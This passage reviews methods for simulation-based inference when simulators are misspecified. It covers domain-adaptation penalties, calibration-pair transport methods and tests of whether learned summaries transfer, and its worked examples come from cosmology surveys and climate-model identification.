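After both steps, the results for σ8 were consistent across all three test sets, including TEST2, which was not used to choose the coefficients. The first step alone produced most of this improvement but left some bias on TEST2. One likely reason is that many small differences, each below the cut, can add up. The second step made the read-outs agree on the real survey.

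For BOSS, the corrected analysis gave Ωm = 0.32 ± 0.02 and σ8 = 0.80 ± 0.02. The error bars are 1.4 and 3.1 times tighter than those from a standard power spectrum analysis and slightly tighter than those from the bispectrum. Pierre and colleagues corrected only the wavelet coefficients, so the comparison measures how informative the corrected coefficients are, not how much each statistic would gain from correction. The posterior was slightly tighter than before the correction, despite the dropped coefficients. It averages ten read-outs and narrowed because they agreed more closely, not because each became more precise.

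### The problem of a single sky

With one observed summary s_obs, the penalty becomes

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + 1 − 2 · average k(s, s_obs),

where s and s′ are simulated summaries. It reaches zero only if every simulated summary coincides with the observed one, and such a summary contains no information. Even a perfect simulator would therefore incur a penalty whenever its summaries were informative. The last term also rewards a transformation that moves the observation to where simulated summaries are most crowded, which can pull the estimates towards the middle of the training range.

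Pierre and colleagues raised λ until the read-outs' disagreement on BOSS dropped sharply, and used the smallest value that achieved this. Agreement is an imperfect guide, because read-outs also agree when the penalty has pushed the observation to the middle. To check for this, the team narrowed the training range of Ωm from 0.1–0.5 to 0.1–0.4. The estimate did not move towards the new midpoint of 0.25.

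They report no such check for σ8, whose estimate of 0.80 is exactly in the middle of the training range (0.6 to 1.0). This may well be correct, since other measurements give similar values, but a bias towards the middle of the range could produce the same estimate. Repeating the analysis with a training range not centred on 0.80 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

*Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Huang, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) introduced the penalty that Pierre and colleagues adapted. Huang and colleagues argue that whether a simulator is wrong depends on the summary. A Gaussian model cannot reproduce the skewness of lopsided data, but it can match their mean and variance, so inference from those two numbers may still work. They first tried the average distance between simulated and observed summaries as the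 penalty. Simulations with very different parameters dominated that average, and the posteriors were too wide even when the simulator was correct. MMD is less sensitive to distant simulations, but the method still returns the prior if λ is too large. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single observed data set, but concentrates training on simulations that resemble it and models the remaining mismatch explicitly.

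### Calibration pairs

Some methods require target data whose parameters are known. RoPE uses a small set of these calibration pairs, then applies optimal transport to match real observations to simulated ones so that the total difference between their learned summaries is as small as possible. It needs a whole batch of new observations at once. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, removed the need for a batch by training one network that can handle new observations one at a time. Their method matched or exceeded RoPE's accuracy but still needed calibration pairs.

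Calibration pairs tie each observation to the right parameters, which matching distributions cannot do. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MA-SBI* that these pairs are often missing where simulation-based inference is most needed. Their method instead shifts each observation by an amount predicted from side information, such as the instructions given to participants in an experiment. RoPE did better than this method in a simulated epidemic with delayed weekend reports, where calibration pairs revealed the whole error. Cosmologists have neither calibration pairs nor an obvious source of such side information.

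### Transport without known parameters

Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, argue that matching distributions doesn't guarantee that a summary keeps its relation to the parameters. The two-number example illustrates this. If θ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the combination x1 − 2·x2 has the same distribution in the source and the target. In the source it equals −θ plus noise with a variance of 1.04, so a read-out learns to reverse the sign. In the target it equals θ plus the same noise, so the read-out's estimates have the wrong sign. The noise in x1 alone has a variance of 1, so the prediction loss is only slightly lower for x1, the correct summary, than for the combination.

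Their method, SPIN, trains two networks that translate data between the simulator and the real world:

1. Translate a simulated observation into one that resembles real data.
2. Translate it back into one that resembles a simulation.
3. Penalise both networks if the read-out can no longer recover the original parameters, which are known because the observation began as a simulation.

For a real observation, SPIN applies only the second translation and then the read-out. Jang and colleagues compared SPIN with the two standard penalties on two simulated systems and two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. The devices produced real measurements at known settings, and they used those settings only to score the estimates. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimates.

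| Method | Epidemic | Pendulum | Wind tunnel | Light tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.059 | 0.77 | 7.8 | 66 |
| MMD penalty | 0.058 | 0.51 | 4.1 | 58 |
| Classifier penalty | 0.059 | 0.57 | 4.3 | 48 |
| SPIN without step 3 | 0.060 | 0.34 | 4.1 | 40 |
| SPIN | 0.059 | 0.29 | 4.1 | 35 |

SPIN was the most accurate on the pendulum and the light tunnel. No method helped in the epidemic, where the simulator was nearly right. On the wind tunnel, SPIN was no more accurate than MMD. Its posteriors gave much more weight to the true setting than MMD's did, but they were still far too narrow. The area between SPIN's coverage curve and the diagonal was 0.28, where 0 is ideal and 0.5 would mean the truth never fell inside the stated regions.

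Step 3 tests the two translations only in combination. If both reversed the sign of θ, the errors would cancel for simulations, but every estimate from real data would have the wrong sign. SPIN also penalises unnecessary changes to the data, which makes such a reversal less likely but does not rule it out.

### Adjusting the summary of the observed data

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) leaves the encoder and the read-out unchanged and adjusts only the summary of the observed data. An additional network, trained on simulations, predicts the distribution of individual observations for any given summary. The method searches for the summary whose predicted distribution is closest to the actual observations, measured by MMD, and passes it to the read-out.

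The method is designed for data sets with some corrupted observations. In one example, 20 of 100 observations were shifted by 8 units, which would move a simple average by 1.6. MMD limits the influence of such outliers, and the adjusted summary was close to that of the clean data. The theoretical guarantee covers only small amounts of contamination, and in the same Gaussian model the method could perform worse when a large share of the observations was corrupted.

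The main tests used 100 independent observations with the same parameters. Distant patches of one sky nearly meet that condition, but an error in a cosmological simulator would affect every patch, so there might be no majority of unaffected patches to recover.

| Method | Data needed from the target | Known target parameters | Use on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of Huang and colleagues | The observed data set | None | Needs retraining |
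| Matching many data sets, as Elsemüller and colleagues do | Many data sets | None | Immediate |
| RoPE | Calibration pairs and a batch of observations | A small set | One batch at a time |
| Successor by Senouf and colleagues | Calibration pairs and unpaired observations | A small set | Immediate |
| SPIN | Many observations | None | Immediate |
| Minimum-distance summaries | Many independent observations with the same parameters | None | Needs a short search |

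### When the true parameters differ

Source and target summaries can differ because of an error or because the true parameters differ, but matching distributions treats any difference as an error. Elsemüller and colleagues tested these two causes separately by training networks to recover small images of handwritten digits from blurred copies, with the pixels of the original image as the parameters. Some targets changed how the camera blurred or corrupted the images, while another kept the camera the same but used digits from a different collection, with narrower margins. The table gives the normalised error for each penalty at the best of three values of λ.

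| Change in the target | No adaptation | Classifier penalty | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blur | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.326 | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| Two rows set to black | 0.326 | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Different digits | 0.252 | 0.342 | 0.312 |

Both penalties reduced the error when the camera changed and increased it when the digits changed. The results also depended heavily on λ. At the largest value, MMD made the source and target summaries indistinguishable by removing nearly all the information from them. With more blur, for instance, the error rose to 0.325, almost twice that without adaptation. The table makes both penalties look better than they would in practice, because picking the best λ this way requires the true images.

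The two-number example shows how matching can remove information about the parameter. Suppose that θ varies in the source as before but is 0 in every target data set, just as all patches of one sky share the same parameters. Then x1 has a variance of 26 in the source and 1 in the target, so using it raises the encoder's penalty. The difference x1 − x2 has a variance of 1.01 in both and matches perfectly, but it contains no information about θ because θ cancels out in the source. A similar effect may explain why adaptation harmed SIA when every target example was a sweep.

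Pierre and colleagues avoided this problem in their first step by comparing simulators at the same parameter values. Cosmologists cannot do the same with the real sky, because they are trying to find its parameters.

### Adapting after the encoder is frozen

Matching also cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. In the original two-number example, the frozen encoder computes s = (x1 + 100·x2)/101. If θ again has a standard deviation of 5 in both simulators, s has a standard deviation of about 5 in the source and 0.11 in the target. Multiplying the target summaries by 45 makes the two distributions match. The estimates then have a typical error of 5.3, slightly worse than always estimating zero, while the old read-out still gives an uncertainty of 0.1. Target labels would correct the reported uncertainty but would not restore the lost information.

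Minimum-distance summaries have the same limit because they leave the encoder unchanged. Mo and Siepel's networks could in principle recover a neglected cue because adaptation retrained their encoders. Translating the data before they reach a frozen encoder can also help. If a translation replaced the useless x2 with a copy of x1, the old encoder would return x1 and lose no information. But learning that translation without target labels is difficult because matching distributions alone would not distinguish a copy of x1 from −x1.

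## Tests of whether a learned summary will transfer

A useful test must distinguish biased answers from lost information, because the two need different remedies. The most direct test is to treat another simulator's data as real observations, since researchers know the parameters that produced the data.

### Holding out whole simulators

The experiments on gravity codes, reionisation and particle jets each contain part of such a test. Together they suggest this protocol:

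1. Choose one simulator as the target. Keep it and its close relatives out of training, tuning and the choice of network.
2. Train several encoders on the remaining simulators with different random seeds, then freeze them.
3. Split the target simulations into a set for fitting read-outs and a set for testing, both covering the full range of parameters.
4. Apply each encoder with its old read-out to the test set, and measure bias and coverage.
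5. Fit a new read-out on the target and measure coverage and posterior volume on the same test set.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a fixed feature and an untrained copy of the encoder, using summaries of similar length.
7. Repeat everything with a different simulator as the target.

Simulators closely related to the test simulator must be left out of training, because a network trained on one of two near-identical simulators will pass a test on the other, as the two ways of marking ionised bubbles in 21cmFAST showed. The test must also cover a range of parameter values, because estimates that drift towards the middle of the training range look unbiased when the true value is near the middle. Pietschke and colleagues used the same test maps for every encoder and for all six sizes of training set, from 100 to 6,517 maps, so easier test maps could not explain a better score.

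Some evidence suggests that encoders and read-outs fail to different degrees. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) applies a network trained on an imperfect simulator to real radio measurements. Refining the first posterior markedly improved the predictions, which suggests that the summaries transferred to the unfamiliar data better than the read-out did.

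Here, the baselines are the fixed feature and the untrained encoder, each with a refitted read-out. The results of steps 4 to 6 can be interpreted as follows.

| Old read-out on the target | Refitted posterior compared with the best baseline | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and calibrated | As tight or tighter | No sign of either failure |
| Biased | As tight or tighter | Bias that refitting removes |
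| Biased | Wider | Bias and lost information |
| Calibrated but wide | Wider | Lost information without bias |

The two-number example from the first section shows how the scores might look. Suppose θ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The trained encoder computes s = (x1 + 100·x2)/101, the fixed feature is x1, and an untrained encoder weights both numbers equally. The table gives typical errors, with the stated uncertainty in brackets where it differs from the error.

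| Summary | Source | Target, old read-out | Target, refitted read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, s | 0.1 | 9.9 (0.1) | 7.1 |
| Fixed, x1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Untrained, (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 5.0 (0.5) | 1.0 |

The trained summary is biased and has lost information. The untrained summary is also biased with its old read-out, but after refitting it performs as well as x1, because its equal weights add little noise from x2. It does worse than s on the source and far better on the target. A real untrained network could do much worse than this one, so the test should include both an untrained network and a fixed feature.

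Matching the baselines doesn't prove that an encoder has kept all the information. Sáez-Casares and colleagues' best single network would pass this test against the power spectrum, even though 19 networks together gave a much tighter posterior. A network trained on the target simulator is a stricter benchmark when there are enough simulations to train one.

An inaccurate new read-out can also make it look as if the summary has lost information. Sáez-Casares and colleagues estimated the error of their interpolator by leaving out 16 of its 256 simulations at a time and predicting the summaries of those 16 from the rest. The average error may be too high for the middle of the parameter range and too low near the edges. Another check is to fit the read-out on increasing numbers of simulations and see whether the posterior is still shrinking.

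Few experiments include all these comparisons. Bayer et al. tested only the old read-out, while Sáez-Casares et al. and Pietschke et al. tested only refitted ones.

### Looking for unusual summaries

Real observations come without known parameters, so researchers can't run the protocol on them. They can still check whether the summary of an observation looks unusual. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, made this easier by training the encoder to produce summaries with a known distribution. They minimise

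L = average of −log q(θ | f(x)) + γ · MMD²(f(x), z),

where f is the encoder, z stands for random draws from a standard Gaussian, and γ sets the weight of the second term. This is the same MMD that domain adaptation uses to compare source and target summaries, but here it needs no target data. In principle the reshaping costs no information, because the read-out can learn to undo it.

After training, the test has four steps:

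1. Pass new source simulations through the encoder to get a reference set of summaries.
2. Calculate the MMD between the reference set and the summaries of the observed data.
3. Replace the observed data with the same number of source simulations and repeat many times, to see how large the MMD becomes by chance.
4. Raise an alarm if the observed value exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the values from step 3.

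This threshold fixes the false alarm rate at 5 per cent but not the rate of missed errors. Khoo and colleagues use a similar threshold to decide whether to adjust the summary of an observation. In their Gaussian example, some corruption went uncorrected because it was too small to trigger the adjustment.

Schmitt and colleagues tried the test on five problems. One was a model of how people make quick decisions, with reaction times summarised in ten numbers. They replaced 10 per cent of the reaction times with fast guesses, very slow responses or both. They then compared the network's posterior with one from a slow but reliable sampling method.

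| Contamination | Error in the posterior | MMD of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

In this case, the alarm grew with the error. But the sampling method used the same wrong model of reaction times as the network, so the table measures how badly the network approximated that model's posterior, not how far either method was from the truth.

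In another experiment, the network inferred 20 numbers describing handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. One version of the network also received the digit's label as input. When the styles became more extreme, this version's average error rose from 0.12 to 0.90, while the MMD rose only from 0.03 to 0.17. On the digit 9, which was not in its training data, the MMD was 2.47 but the error was smaller, at 0.69. Schmitt and colleagues call the test a reliable proxy for trustworthiness. It detected both changes, but the change with the larger MMD had the smaller error.

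The test is also more reliable with more observations. For a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic, it detected a missing group of infected people 63 per cent of the time from one time series, and nearly always from five. It detected no error when applied to the real German case numbers, which are a single series. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period, but the result supports this only weakly, because with one series the test misses such an error more than a third of the time.

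The test also works with hand-designed summaries. Schmitt and colleagues used four numbers describing where cancer cells and the surrounding tissue cells lie, such as the average distance between them. Their simulator did not allow for dead tissue, and when dead tissue affected 75 per cent of the cells, the test detected the problem almost every time.

### Errors that leave the summary looking normal

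The simplest of the five experiments shows how the size of the summary affects the test. Each data set had 100 points in a plane, and the network had to estimate their mean position. With a two-number summary, which is enough for this task, the test detected a change in the range of true means but missed a change in the scatter of the points. The scatter has little effect on the average of 100 points, since raising the variance of each point from 1 to 5 raises the variance of their average from 0.01 to only 0.05.

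When the summary had four numbers, the test detected both kinds of change, but the posteriors also became less accurate when the scatter changed. Schmitt and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off, because a summary that responds to more features of the data can reveal more errors but can also be distorted by more of them.

The two-number summary missed a change that did little damage, but a shortcut can cause a large error while the summary looks normal. Suppose θ in the two-number example varies in the source with a standard deviation of 10, so that s does too. If the true θ is 10 in the target, where x2 is only noise, s is about 0.1. That is almost exactly in the middle of the source range, so a test on the summary finds nothing unusual. But the old read-out returns 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which misses the truth by about 100 stated standard deviations. Dividing s by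 10 to give it a standard Gaussian distribution would not help the test detect this error.

Many target data sets with different values of θ would reveal the problem, because their summaries would all lie close to zero. Patches of one sky would not reveal it, because they share the same θ, and their summaries would scatter around 0.1 by about 0.1, as would the summaries of patches from a source universe with θ = 0.1.

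The raw data do reveal the mismatch, since x1 and x2 differ by about 10 in this observation but by about 1 in the source. The encoder discards this difference because it carries no information about θ in the source. A test could therefore use a second summary, made for checking, that includes features the read-out does not need, such as x1 − x2.

Even the raw data are not always enough, because when θ is close to zero the pair is also ordinary in the source. Over all values of θ, a test on x1 − x2 with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would detect about 84 per cent of single observations from the target, but about 98 per cent of the answers would be wrong by more than two stated standard deviations.

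Another test is the posterior predictive check, in which one draws parameter values from the posterior, runs the source simulator at each, and sees whether the results resemble the real observation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the few checks that are sensitive to a wrong simulator. The check can also fail when the simulator is correct but the inference is poor, and passing it does not prove that the simulator is correct.

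The result depends on which feature of the data one compares. In the example with θ = 10, the posterior predicts x1 near 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so the observed value of 10 is far outside the prediction. The observed value of s, however, fits perfectly. Berklas and Pober's fits with the wrong version of 21cmFAST also matched the power spectrum well.

### Comparing simulators at each smoothing scale

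Simulators usually agree better on large scales than on small ones, so a useful test should also show the scale at which they start to disagree. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025) trained one encoder to work at any smoothing scale by blurring each training map by a random amount and giving the encoder that amount as an extra input. The finest structure left in the maps ranged from about k = 2 to 45 h/Mpc.

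The encoder summarised each map as 40 numbers and was trained to maximise the summary's mutual information with two cosmological parameters and four feedback settings. A normalising flow then learned the probability density of the summaries at each smoothing scale. A map whose summary has a low density is unusual for the training simulator. This test responds only to differences that change the summary, whereas PQMass compares whole maps and can respond to harmless differences.

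Akhmetzhanova and colleagues trained their network on Astrid and treated IllustrisTNG and SIMBA as mock universes. They took 405 maps from each suite, all with Ωm = 0.3, σ8 = 0.8 and standard feedback settings, and ranked the probability density of each map's summary against the densities for Astrid maps with the same settings. If a suite were identical to Astrid, its average rank would be 50 per cent.

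With heavy smoothing, the three suites looked alike. With less smoothing, the average rank for total matter fell to about 20 per cent for SIMBA but only to about 45 per cent for IllustrisTNG. For gas, both fell below 20 per cent. Even a rank of 20 per cent doesn't show that a single map is unusual, since a fifth of Astrid's own maps rank lower, so the test relies on averaging over many maps.

To check whether unusual summaries went with wrong answers, the researchers measured the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, which is ideally 0. This area rose from below 0.05 with heavy smoothing to about 0.1 for total matter and 0.15 to 0.25 for gas at the finest scales. Within each kind of map, the test therefore showed reasonably well at which scales the answers start to go wrong.

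The test was less good at predicting how wrong the answers would be. On gas maps, the answers were worse for IllustrisTNG than for SIMBA, although the IllustrisTNG summaries looked less unusual. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues note that an effect can also bias the answer without making the summary unusual, for example when the effect of feedback resembles that of a lower σ8.

For a real survey, no one could choose reference maps with the same parameters as the data. One could instead use simulations run at the inferred parameters, but a biased estimate would give the wrong reference.

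### Similarity between a network's layers

A network's inner layers may reveal a failure that its final summary hides. Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, examined the layers of convolutional networks already trained on CAMELS maps. They used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works as follows:

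1. Pass a batch of 50 maps through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. For each layer, make a table K of how similar its outputs are for every pair of maps, and centre the table so that its rows and columns average zero.
3. Compare the tables K and L of two layers by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, written K · L.

The result is

CKA = (K · L) / √((K · K)(L · L)),

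which equals 1 if both layers find the same maps similar to each other. A low value means that the network has rearranged the maps between one layer and the other.

| Maps | Training suite | Test suite | R² for Ωm | R² for σ8 | Similarity of different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas temperature | IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | Low |
| Gas temperature | IllustrisTNG | SIMBA | 0.16 | −10.61 | High |
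| Total matter | SIMBA | SIMBA | 0.99 | 0.98 | Similar to the row below |
| Total matter | SIMBA | IllustrisTNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | Similar to the row above |

When the temperature network failed on SIMBA, large blocks of its layers represented the maps in nearly the same way, as if the later layers were adding little. The total-matter network's layers kept their usual pattern of similarity on SIMBA. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures this similarity, can be calculated without knowing the true parameters, so the method could be used on real observations.

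The evidence comes from one failure and one success, and the two involved different kinds of map. Temperature maps differ much more between the suites, so high CKA similarity might indicate very unfamiliar inputs rather than failure itself. A better test would use total-matter maps from Astrid, on which a network trained on IllustrisTNG estimates σ8 badly even though the maps look similar. If CKA changed there too, it would be detecting something not apparent from how the maps look. Gondhalekar and colleagues propose training networks to keep the same pattern of CKA on unfamiliar data, but they did not try this, and a network could match the pattern without giving better estimates.

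### Naming the simulator

A simpler way to look for differences between simulators is to train a classifier to identify which simulator produced a map. If it succeeds on maps it wasn't trained on, the simulators leave recognisable traces that another network could use. This doesn't show that a network trained to estimate parameters uses them.

Climate scientists have done this with the global climate models they use for projections. In *Using artificial intelligence to identify CMIP6 models from daily SLP maps*, Yiou and Thao had a network identify the source of a single day's map of sea-level air pressure over the North Atlantic. The possible sources were 16 climate models and one reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. The network was right for more than about 60 per cent of summer maps, where guessing would give about 6 per cent. It did much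 worse in other seasons, especially winter. The models' average pressure patterns are very similar, but the network could still often tell their daily summer maps apart.

The source of a daily temperature map is even easier to identify. Other climate researchers removed each day's global average and each location's usual seasonal cycle from the maps of 43 models and four observational data sets. A convolutional network still identified the correct source for 83 per cent of the maps, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. It also identified the correct model for about 70 per cent of maps from simulations of the 2090s, after severe warming. The features that identify a simulator can therefore persist when the simulated conditions change greatly.

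Most of the network's mistakes were confusions between models from the same institution or with shared code. This suggests using a classifier in the protocol to find simulators that should be held out together. If the classifier keeps confusing two simulators, success on one after training on the other is weak evidence of robustness.

A classifier's failure to identify the simulator is weaker evidence than its success. When the climate researchers asked only whether a temperature map came from a model or from observations, a linear classifier had no skill once they had removed the seasonal cycle, but a convolutional network was right about 94 per cent of the time. A classifier can also fail because it isn't given the simulation parameters. Suppose that x2 follows θ in one simulator and −θ in another, with θ distributed symmetrically around zero. No classifier can distinguish the simulators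 using x2 alone, yet a read-out that uses x2 gives answers with the wrong sign in one of them. Giving the classifier the true θ as well would expose the difference, but researchers can do this only with simulations, not with real data.

### Errors that all simulators share

All of these tests can miss an error shared by all the available simulators. If x2 follows θ in every simulator but is noise in the real world, the trained encoder will pass every held-out test and beat x1 each time. The average of a weak-lensing map is such a cue, since every simulator provides it and no survey can measure it. Comparing real data with simulations can reveal a shared error, but only if the comparison includes a feature that the error changes.

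The climate maps show that such shared differences exist. The 94 per cent figure for telling models from observations comes from tests on models left out of training along with their close relatives. The classifier could recognise an unfamiliar model as a model, so it must have relied largely on patterns that many models share and observations lack. Some hidden overlap in code between institutions may have helped. The result does not show that these patterns would bias any particular estimate, but holding out one climate model after another would not test for such a bias.

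Where the true answer becomes known later, researchers can check a network against it. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, trained a network on simulated stock orders to forecast deliveries to a retailer's warehouses under a new ordering policy. They then compared its forecasts with what happened in two past deployments. In the first, the simulator's order quantities explained only 24 per cent of the variation in the real ones. Yet the network's average error was 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points lower than when the same network was trained on real data from earlier policies. In the second deployment, it was 12.5 to 18.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that a simulator's fidelity is an incomplete measure of its value for training.

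Cosmologists cannot check an estimate from real data against the true Ωm. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of observation that respond differently to feedback and other uncertain physics. If lensing maps and gas maps of the same universe gave incompatible values of σ8, at least one analysis would have to be wrong. Agreement would be reassuring only to the extent that the two analyses rely on different approximations.
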